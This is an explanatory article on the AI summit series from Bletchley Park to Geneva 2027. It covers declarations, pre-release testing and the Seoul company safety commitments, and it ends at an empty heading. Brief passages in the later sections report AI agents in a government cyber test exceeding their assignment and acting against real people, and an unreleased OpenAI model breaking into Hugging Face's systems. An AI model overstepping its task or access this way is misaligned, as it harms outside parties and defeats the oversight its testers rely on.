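# The international AI summits since Bletchley Park and Geneva's role in AI governance

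## What are the AI summits, and how do they differ from the UN's meetings in Geneva?

The AI summits are international meetings where heads of government, ministers and executives of the large AI companies discuss artificial intelligence. The host asks governments to endorse a joint text. Britain held the first summit in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the country estate where its codebreakers worked during the Second World War. South Korea, France and India held the next three, and Switzerland will hold the fifth in Geneva in June 2027. The summits are separate from the United Nations, which has its own forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. AI governance means the laws, institutions and informal understandings that steer how people build and use the technology. The UN forum first met in July 2026, also in Geneva.

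The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, lists the first four summits in its *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*. Digital Watch reported the hosts for 2027 and 2028 in *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

| Date | Place | Host | Official title | Next host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit | South Korea |
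| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul, largely by video link | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | AI Seoul Summit | France |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris | France, with India as co-chair | AI Action Summit | India |
| 16–20 February 2026 | New Delhi | India | AI Impact Summit | Switzerland |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva | Switzerland | Geneva AI Summit | United Arab Emirates (2028) |

### How a summit comes about

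Many large diplomatic conferences rest on a treaty. For example, states agreed a climate convention, which set up a secretariat (a permanent office that does the day-to-day work) that organises the yearly climate conferences. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, an Oxford-led memo written before the Paris meeting, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) point out that the AI summits began with no founding document or organisation behind them. They propose a small standing team and a fixed way of choosing hosts, but the series still has no permanent secretariat.

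The summit series has no members to vote on a host, so a country becomes host by offering. In June 2025 the Swiss government announced that it intended to hold a summit in Geneva (Swiss Federal Council, *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027*, 2025). By January 2026 it had secured the money, and in February President Guy Parmelin told the New Delhi summit that Geneva would be next, as Digital Watch reported.

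The host country decides whom to invite to a summit. Britain invited 27 countries and the European Union to Bletchley Park, according to Velasco and colleagues, and about 150 people came, including company executives and academics. Some sessions are smaller than the full summit. The *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which came from the leaders' session at Seoul, lists ten countries and the EU. China, which had endorsed the Bletchley text six months earlier, is not among them. Participation was broader at the Paris summit, where the Carnegie Endowment counts over a hundred countries.

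The host also sets the agenda. Britain published five objectives two months ahead, most of them about the safety of the most capable models. France chose five topics, including the future of work. India organised its meeting under seven headings, which it called Chakras. The agenda also determines whether participants review earlier promises. The schedule in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) has a few participants reporting to the leaders' session on how they were meeting their Bletchley commitments, but no rule requires the next host to repeat the exercise.

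Hosts do not usually publish drafts of the joint text. EU documents are the best source on how it is written, because the European Commission needs the member states' agreement before it endorses a summit text. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence for People* (2025) describes the process for the Paris summit. In November 2024 the Commission told the member states that it planned to take part and to endorse the resulting statements. The states' delegates discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and sent written comments. They received a final version, revised in response to those comments, on 4 February, six days before the summit opened.

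The Seoul summit was more rushed. In the Council of the European Union's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024), the Commission explains that it learned only "at a late stage" which documents the organisers wanted signed. Delegates saw drafts of three texts on 8 May and the final versions on 13 May, for a summit that began on 21 May. The note proposed allowing last-minute changes of wording that did not affect the substance of the EU's positions.

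The list of endorsing countries is the last part of a summit declaration to be settled. Three days before the Paris summit, the text in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) still began "Participants from XX countries". A year later, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), circulated nine days before leaders met in New Delhi, had "(number)" in the same place and listed the endorsing countries as A, B and C. The published version differs little from that draft beyond spelling and punctuation. At the summit, heads of government or their officials decide whether to endorse the text rather than negotiate its wording.

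Governments can decide late whether to sign a summit declaration. When the New Delhi talks ended on Friday 20 February, the declaration had not appeared. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that more than 70 countries had signed and that he was hoping for over 80, according to Arab News's *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026). The text came out on Saturday with the backing of 86 countries and two international organisations, as Daily Sabah reported in *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now lists 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. New Zealand joined the Bletchley text almost a year after that summit. A government that dislikes a text can leave its name off, as the United States did in Paris.

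A host may also publish a chair's summary, its own account of the talks, which no one else has to endorse. The summits leave out military AI. A footnote to the Paris statement restricts the statement to civil uses, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". Some governments discuss military uses in a separate series of meetings, which the Netherlands and South Korea started in February 2023.

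### What "frontier AI" means, and what kinds of promise exist

Much of what the early summits produced concerns frontier AI, roughly the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and answer a chemistry question, while a narrow system does a single job. The definition that governments agreed in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) covers highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It also includes narrow systems whose capabilities could cause harm. The definition used at Seoul, as the law firm Freshfields gave it in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), mentions only general-purpose models.

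Neither definition sets a numerical threshold, such as an amount of computing power or a test score, so what counts as frontier AI changes each time a company releases something better. A model that counted in November 2023 would not count in December 2026. A promise about "frontier AI" therefore applies to whatever is newest when the promise has to be kept.

The promises themselves come in several legal forms, and news reports often run them together under the word "agreement".

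A **declaration** is a text that governments endorse at a summit. It states shared aims but creates no legal duty that anyone can enforce. In the Bletchley text, governments "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage", and the New Delhi text uses the word "voluntary" ten times. The EU processes these documents under a procedure for "non-binding instruments". Critics at home and abroad can still quote a declaration back at a government that ignores it.

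A **voluntary company commitment** is a promise by a company that no one else can enforce unless a legislature later turns it into law. The main example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at Seoul. Amazon, OpenAI, the Chinese developer Zhipu and others each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the Paris summit. The text, reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, calls these promises "voluntary commitments". The *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the British account of the first summit, records that several participants thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory basis.

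A **technical standard** is a detailed specification of, for example, how to test a system for a certain fault or how to label a synthetic image so that other software can recognise the label. Engineers and officials draft standards in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Using a standard is normally optional, but a regulator can enforce it once a law refers to it, and a customer can enforce it once a contract does, so a standard can end up mattering more than a communiqué.

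A **treaty** binds the states that ratify it. The other parties can hold a state to it, and so can courts if national law or the treaty gives them the power. The summits have produced no treaties. At Bletchley Park, Britain and other countries welcomed a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the EU, was negotiating it.

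### Four events that people mix up

**The summit series** is the sequence in the table above. National governments run it, each in its own country, and guests come by invitation.

**The Geneva AI Summit** is the fifth meeting in that series. It takes place at Palexpo, an exhibition centre in Geneva, under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Switzerland intends to include researchers, companies and civil society as well as governments and international organisations. The two Swiss ministries responsible for communications and foreign affairs are organising it.

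**The Global Dialogue** is a UN meeting created by the General Assembly. Every UN member state may take part without being selected by a host. The first session, on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to a Swiss news agency report published by La Télé, *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The UN Scientific Panel, a group of 40 experts, reports to the Dialogue.

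Diplomats call a process multilateral when governments make the decisions, and multistakeholder when companies, researchers and civil society also take part. The Global Dialogue grew out of the multilateral tradition, and some governments want it to be more open. At the first session, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process on behalf of the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about forty countries (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026).

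**The AI for Good Global Summit** is older than the other three. ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, has run it as a conference and exhibition since 2017, with a break from in-person meetings during the pandemic. Its themes for 2026 ranged from health and agriculture to robotics and technical standards. According to ITU's own figures in *Side event AI4Good Global Summit* (2026), it grew from about 500 people in the first year to 11,000 in 2025. It is separate from both the summit series and the Global Dialogue, although it is called a summit and run by a UN agency.

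The AI summits are easy to confuse with the UN's meetings in Geneva. AI for Good and the Global Dialogue both took place there in the same week of July 2026. Rösti announced the dates of the 2027 summit at the Global Dialogue, then spoke about it again at AI for Good. *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026), from the Indian news agency ANI, reported that ITU and UN partners would co-host the summit, but the event listing in the Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* names only the two Swiss ministries as organisers. The listing also says that the summit will take place alongside AI for Good, so similar confusion is likely in June 2027.

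### International Geneva

"International Geneva" is the usual name for the international organisations, diplomatic missions and non-governmental bodies based in Geneva. The UN has its main European office there, in the Palais des Nations, the former seat of the League of Nations. ITU, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN agencies for labour, intellectual property and meteorology have their headquarters in the city, as do the UN's human rights office and its refugee agency. The World Trade Organization, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the standards bodies ISO and IEC, which are not part of the UN, are also based there. CERN, the particle physics laboratory, is on the city's outskirts.

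Most governments keep a permanent mission in Geneva to deal with the UN bodies there. A small country that could not afford to send a delegation to Seoul or New Delhi may well have a diplomat living near Palexpo. Some UN bodies with a stake in AI are based elsewhere, however. The General Assembly sits in New York, and UNESCO, which drew up the UN's recommendation on the ethics of AI, is in Paris.

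## Why did the series begin at Bletchley Park, and what was agreed there?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few weeks after Rishi Sunak became Britain's prime minister, and by early 2023 it had 100 million monthly users. In a white paper in March 2023, Sunak's government called specific rules for the models behind ChatGPT "premature" and left existing regulators to deal with the uses of AI in their own fields (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*). Eight months later, Sunak met the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, and the heads of the largest AI companies at Bletchley Park, where they discussed whether people could lose control of the technology.

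Two public letters raised concern about the risks of AI in spring 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, called for a six-month pause in training models larger than OpenAI's GPT-4. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, published a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. All three also met Sunak that month and suggested that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. A House of Lords committee had proposed a London summit on the ethical use of AI in 2018, but it never took place.

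Sunak announced the summit on 7 June. The UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, partly promotes Britain, describing it as third in the world in AI and able to act faster since leaving the EU. But as Ritchie and colleagues point out, Britain lacked Washington's direct influence over the AI industry, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight. It did have Google DeepMind, many researchers and a new £100 million taskforce on AI models. Britain could not impose rules on AI, but hosting a summit was a way to have a say in them.

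It also suited a government that did not want to legislate. A week before the summit, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak said Britain would not "rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. He also said companies should not be "marking their own homework". His answer to both problems was an AI safety institute, a state body that would test the models itself. He quoted the one-sentence statement on extinction risk, but told the public not to lose sleep over it and added that some experts thought extinction would never happen.

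### The row over China, and the two days

In June the government talked of working with "likeminded allies". By September it had invited China, and it confirmed the invitation during a spying row that included the arrest of a parliamentary researcher, according to LBC's *China invited to Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (2023).

Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to ask him to withdraw China's invitation. She argued that no reasonable person would expect China to keep to anything agreed at the summit (HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit* quotes the letter). She also wrote that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control, and reminded Sunak that Britain had ordered the Chinese company Huawei's equipment out of its 5G networks for similar reasons (reported in the trade press, *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*).

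*What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), summarizes a discussion in which experts had already made the case for inviting China. China was likely to be shut out of talks at the OECD and the G7, whose members are mostly rich democracies. Its own AI policy was still taking shape, and several attendees thought it would be more inclined to reject principles that Western states had drafted without it, though one attendee disagreed. Sunak argued that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

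Truss's objection mattered less than either side expected because the text China signed contains very few commitments that a government could break, which also limits the signature's value.

The organisers dealt with the problem by splitting the summit. The first day, 1 November, was the open one, with eight roundtables of ministers, researchers, companies and civil society groups. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the one on unpredictable leaps in capability. On the second day Sunak chaired a smaller meeting of what Britain called like-minded governments. Britain did not list China among them, and the Chinese vice-minister for science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, was missing from the official photograph. The next day his ministry told Reuters that he had attended, according to Kontan's *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*. Britain would not explain. Oliver Dowden, the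 deputy prime minister, had said earlier in the week that it "might not be appropriate" for China to join some sessions.

The final session was closed. Cuéllar, who then headed the Carnegie Endowment, took part and describes it in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (2023). The leaders and company heads discussed at what level of capability a model becomes dangerous, how one country could check that another was keeping its commitments, and how to engage China.

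### The Bletchley Declaration

Governments published the declaration on the first day. All 28 countries represented at the summit endorsed it, as did the EU. They included the United States and countries outside the West, such as China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, but not Russia.

The Bletchley Declaration describes two ways in which frontier AI could cause serious harm. People could misuse a model on purpose, or a model could behave in ways its makers did not intend and could not control. The signatories are "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about disinformation, which frontier models could make worse. They accept that nobody fully understands what the models can do, which makes the risks hard to predict. Their strongest warning is of the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States and China had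 not previously signed such a warning together. The declaration does not mention extinction, although warnings of it had helped to bring about the summit.

The declaration also covers AI already in use in housing, jobs, education, health and justice. The signatories say bias, privacy, fairness, transparency and human oversight are among the issues that need attention.

What they undertook to do is modest. They agreed to:

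- identify the safety risks they all worry about, and build a shared scientific understanding of them;
- develop policies in their own countries to match those risks, while "recognising our approaches may differ";
- support an international network of research on frontier AI safety;
- keep talking, and meet again in 2024.

The signatories also said that companies building frontier models have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. Each government could decide what policy was proportionate, though the signatories recommended that it also be "pro-innovation". A signatory could meet most of these terms by publishing a national policy and attending the next summit.

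The declaration has large omissions. It does not require developers to test a model before release, and it sets no level of capability at which they must stop. It creates no licensing system and assigns nobody to check whether signatories do what they said they would. It does not mention copyright or openly downloadable models.

Participants also discussed tougher ideas. According to the UK government's summary from the chair, some suggested treating models as dangerous until their developers prove otherwise, with "gates" that a model must pass before release. Others wanted governments to test models early in training, or wanted an infallible off-switch for any AI that runs critical infrastructure. The participants agreed to return to these proposals in South Korea and France. Every country backed only one concrete product, a scientific report now called the International AI Safety Report,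 led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

### The understanding on testing models before release

On the second day a smaller group endorsed a different text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). News reports often confuse it with the declaration, as did Cuéllar, who wrote that 28 governments, including China, had signed up to testing before release. The official list has ten countries and the EU. The countries are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China, India, Brazil and all the African signatories of the declaration are absent. China's technology ministry declined to tell Reuters why China was not on the list. The list also includes ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

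British documents differ on how much the companies promised. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak called the outcome a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release. According to the chair's summary, the companies agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation" of their next models. In the statement itself, the weakest of the three, governments and companies "recognised the importance" of collaborating on testing, but no company committed to hand over a particular model to anyone by a set date. Governments "plan" to invest in testers, "depending on their circumstances", and "will plan to" share results.

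In a clause that later proved important, each government accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate the frontier models developed in its own country. Most of the ten companies are American, so the main responsibility fell to the US government. Britain could test American models only because the companies let it. In June 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had offered British researchers early access, as Morrison reported in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*. The British government said at the launch of its new institute that the institute would not certify any system as "safe" and would have no responsibility for release decisions, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

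The arrangement started badly. In 2024 Politico reported, in findings summarised by the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to give the institute their models before release and that only Google DeepMind had. Access then improved. Ritchie and colleagues quote Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had expected a government testing body to go "extraordinarily wrong" but found that it ran large-scale tests as soon as it received a model. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that by late 2026 the institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, had found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. It still has no legal power to demand a model, and only legislation could give it that power.

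In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had gone beyond their assignment during a cybersecurity test and taken sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests while it tightened internet access and added live monitoring. According to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had resumed most of its testing by the start of October.

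In late September the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to ensure that American systems were secure before partners saw the models, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute, as Kelly noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). The Trump administration reversed its decision on 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), and access resumed after 17 days.

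The Bletchley statement did not rule this out. It made the developer's home government responsible for ensuring that evaluations happen, and asked governments to share results only where they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". Pre-release testing by a foreign government became routine after Bletchley, which few people would have predicted in 2022, but it depends on the companies' goodwill and, since 2026, on the US government's consent.

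### Distant risks and present harms

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including human rights groups, trade union bodies and academics, wrote to Sunak. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) gives the organisers' account of the letter. The signatories complained that the summit had "marginalised" the workers and communities most affected by AI. They called it a closed-door event, too concerned with speculation about remote existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules" (quoted in Ekklesia).

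Ministers later defended the choice of participants, telling UK Parliament that they had gathered views from hundreds of British stakeholders before the summit. The Royal Society, the British Academy and others had also hosted preparatory talks, and some civil society groups attended the summit, including its final session. But being consulted beforehand gives a group less influence than taking part in the discussions, and the testing statement listed ten companies but no union or rights group.

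The chair's summary records the view that work on frontier risks does not exclude work on present ones, and the discussions support this better than the declaration does. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of notes from the roundtable chairs, includes a session on AI in society chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford University. Its participants sided with the critics and used the language of frontier risk for known harms, calling them "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights". The critics were right about the declaration, whose specific agenda for cooperation covers only frontier risk. The declaration includes a sentence on the need to address bias and privacy, but no programme of work on them.

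Their case was weaker when they treated the frontier risks as remote. In 2023, even the participants in the roundtable on loss of control thought that current systems posed no existential risk, because those systems needed human prompting and usually failed at long plans. But they also thought that nobody could rule out the danger from later systems, and they raised the possibility of pausing some development. Three years later, the agents in the British institute's own tests no longer fitted the roundtable's description of the 2023 systems.

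The complaint about company influence is harder to settle. The heads of three AI companies had urged Sunak to lead a summit, and the same industry then helped to shape a voluntary system. But a government that has decided not to legislate can only test models if the companies agree, so it has to invite them. The objection is really to the decision not to legislate, which Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, attacked. He called for binding requirements on developers and labelled Sunak the "inaction man". Labour won the 2024 election on a promise to introduce such rules, but as of November 2026 companies were still giving the institute access to their models voluntarily.

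### What Britain, the United States and China gained

Britain gained the most in standing. Sunak had a text signed by the United States and China, a testing institute that companies took seriously and a series of summits that began on British soil. The Institute for Government, a think tank, judged the result a success in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, but thought other countries had "humoured" Britain's claim to leadership as much as embraced it. There was also an economic return, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe as a cluster of testing firms and think tanks around the institute and the summit that provides 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. Some of that cluster predates Bletchley; the AI company Faculty, one of their examples, was quoted in the press release that announced the summit.

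The United States gave up very little. Days before the summit, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that legally required developers of the most advanced models to report their training runs and safety tests to the American government, but not to any other. Harris announced an American safety institute during the trip. The testing statement, agreed by a group that did not include China, also let the United States keep the leading role in overseeing its own companies.

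China was included in the summit, though it could easily have been left out, and the declaration's wording let it regulate AI in its own way. It did not commit to letting outsiders test Chinese models. Wu called for countries to share AI knowledge and release the technology on open-source terms, according to the South China Morning Post. The declaration mentions neither open source nor the US export controls that had restricted China's access to the most advanced chips since October 2022.

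## What was promised in Seoul, and was it kept?

The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced three texts. National leaders endorsed a declaration on 21 May, ministers endorsed a longer statement the next day, and sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies' promises were the most specific and had a deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025, so outsiders have been able to check them. Twelve of the eventual twenty signatories published the safety framework they had promised. Most of these frameworks are vague about when the company would stop developing or deploying a model, and four of the leading developers have since loosened their promises to stop.

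### Who signed which text

Ten countries and the EU endorsed the leaders' declaration, the same group that had endorsed the testing statement at Bletchley Park. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both government texts. The leaders called for compatible national rules on AI and, in an annex, backed a network of AI safety institutes. They said they "note" the companies' commitments but took on no duty to enforce them.

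The ministerial statement has more signatories (27 countries and the EU), including Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. France, India and Switzerland, the hosts of the next three summits, signed it.

China signed neither text. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that Chinese officials joined the ministers' discussion of safety, but it does not explain why China didn't sign. Ritchie and colleagues point out that China endorsed the Paris statement nine months later, so it had not withdrawn from the summit series. Brazil, another Bletchley signatory, is also missing from both Seoul lists.

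Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai, was the only Chinese firm among the third text's original sixteen signatories. MLex (2025) reported that two more, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's best-known developers, have not signed. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found strong similarities between the Seoul text and a domestic pledge that 17 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, had made.

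### What the companies promised

The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an online archive of AI policy documents. The companies undertook to:

1. assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them and give specific examples;
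3. explain how they will keep risk below those thresholds, including how they will protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run);
4. set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and go ahead only if they judge that the remaining risk is below it;
5. "in the extreme", not develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep the risk below the threshold;
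6. publish a safety framework covering severe risks by the Paris summit.

They also promised to assign staff and money to this work and to report publicly on their progress, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows how the steps fit together. It sets two levels of dangerous capability in each field of risk. In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological threat. OpenAI may then deploy it only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A model reaches the "Critical" level if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

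Under the Seoul text, each company chooses its own thresholds, tests its own models and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It should consult its home government "as appropriate". A company can change its framework without breaking its commitment, provided that it publishes the changes and gives reasons. The promise not to develop or deploy has no exception for what competitors are doing.

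### How many published a framework

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a frontier AI safety policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The twelve are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, has a stake in these policies because it first proposed them in 2023.

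Another METR page, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight signatories that defaulted, including all three Chinese signatories.

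Many of the twelve announced their frameworks shortly before the Paris deadline or after it. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had announced more than half of the existing frameworks during 2025, and the deadline fell about six weeks into the year. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed in Seoul, so the deadline required nothing new of them.

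The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the most recent check, rates nine developers on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Seven of the nine had signed in Seoul, and two of those seven, Zhipu and Mistral, had still not published a framework sixteen months after the deadline. Zhipu's chief executive has signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

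Publishing a framework was only part of the promise. METR also recorded what each framework contained, and the table shows its findings alongside the full list of twenty signatories.

| Element | Signatories that had it, out of 20 | Published frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Published framework | 12 | |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
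| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |

Even before the changes of 2026, only six companies, fewer than a third of the signatories, had all four core elements of what they promised in Seoul on paper. They were Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

### How specific the thresholds are

The Seoul text includes the criterion that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached," which few of the published thresholds would meet.

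*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and the median was 18%. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their capability thresholds. Companies typically set a threshold at "meaningful uplift", meaning significant extra help to an attacker, without defining how much help is meaningful. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to trick a model.

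There are exceptions, such as OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model crosses it by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time such an improvement took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. An outsider with the right data could check whether a model had crossed it.

These scores do not measure compliance with the Seoul commitments, because the criteria are much stricter. Stelling and colleagues also looked only at documents, and a company may do more or less in practice than it promises in public. Their employer, the non-profit SaferAI, helped to write G42's framework, which came third. Their most useful finding is that a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so the low scores are partly a matter of choice.

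Microsoft defends the qualitative thresholds in its framework by arguing that methods for assessing frontier AI are still young and that it needs flexibility. Stelling and colleagues accept that this makes sense if a framework is mainly a tool for a company's own learning. But the Seoul signatories promised to be accountable to outsiders, who cannot hold a company to a threshold as vague as "meaningful".

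### Which companies weakened their promises

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them, and neither clearly justified the changes. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August it had removed that commitment and replaced "would" with "may" in much of the document. Its promise to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency became a statement that it may do so.

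Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework removed a numerical example from its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. The earlier version mentioned a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress, while the new one refers only to "historical rates". Version 3.0 also replaced three named oversight councils with an unnamed "appropriate governance function", but it extended coverage of manipulation and of models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. The Seoul text requires companies to give reasons for changes like these.

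The more important change is that some companies' safety rules now depend on what competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI added a line saying that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", as Fortune (2025) reported. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify a deployment by comparing the added risk with that from competitors' models. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" enable an attack, so Meta's model could fall below the threshold if a rival's is equally dangerous. If one company lowers its standards, the others may lower theirs without breaking their own rules.

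Anthropic went furthest and explained itself most fully. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first framework of this kind. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The policy made an exception for extreme emergencies, which Anthropic widened in October 2024, five months after Seoul, to cover cases where rivals reached a dangerous level without equivalent protections. On 24 February 2026, it dropped the pause commitment.

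In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund explain why the company changed its policy. The total risk depends on every developer, so if Anthropic stopped alone, less careful companies could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to deny that a model had reached a threshold, because the admission could trigger very expensive protections or a pause. The company kept its existing protections and now publishes a risk report every three to six months. But it moved stronger measures, such as security good enough to stop a state from stealing its models, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

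Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of what a company will do to a commitment it would not keep. But they say a company that broke a pause commitment would have faced public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, while one that kept it would have sent a costly and therefore credible warning. Neither happens when a company admits to unacceptable risk in a report and justifies the release anyway. They also worry that other companies will abandon pause commitments without publishing such reports.

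Anthropic has been candid about its changes, which satisfies the part of the Seoul text about explaining them, but it has not kept the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below its threshold. Anthropic could have made the same argument about competition in May 2024, when it signed without any such condition.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute were harsher in July 2026. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, and one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute campaigned for a pause in 2023 and is hardly neutral, but seven outside experts did the grading, and Stelling and colleagues document several of the same changes.

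A month later, OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. By then, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI changed several of its safety practices and began to rewrite the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The framework had worked to the extent that OpenAI tested for the danger and disclosed the result. OpenAI decides what goes into the new version, including whether it is stricter or looser.

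### What the law has taken over

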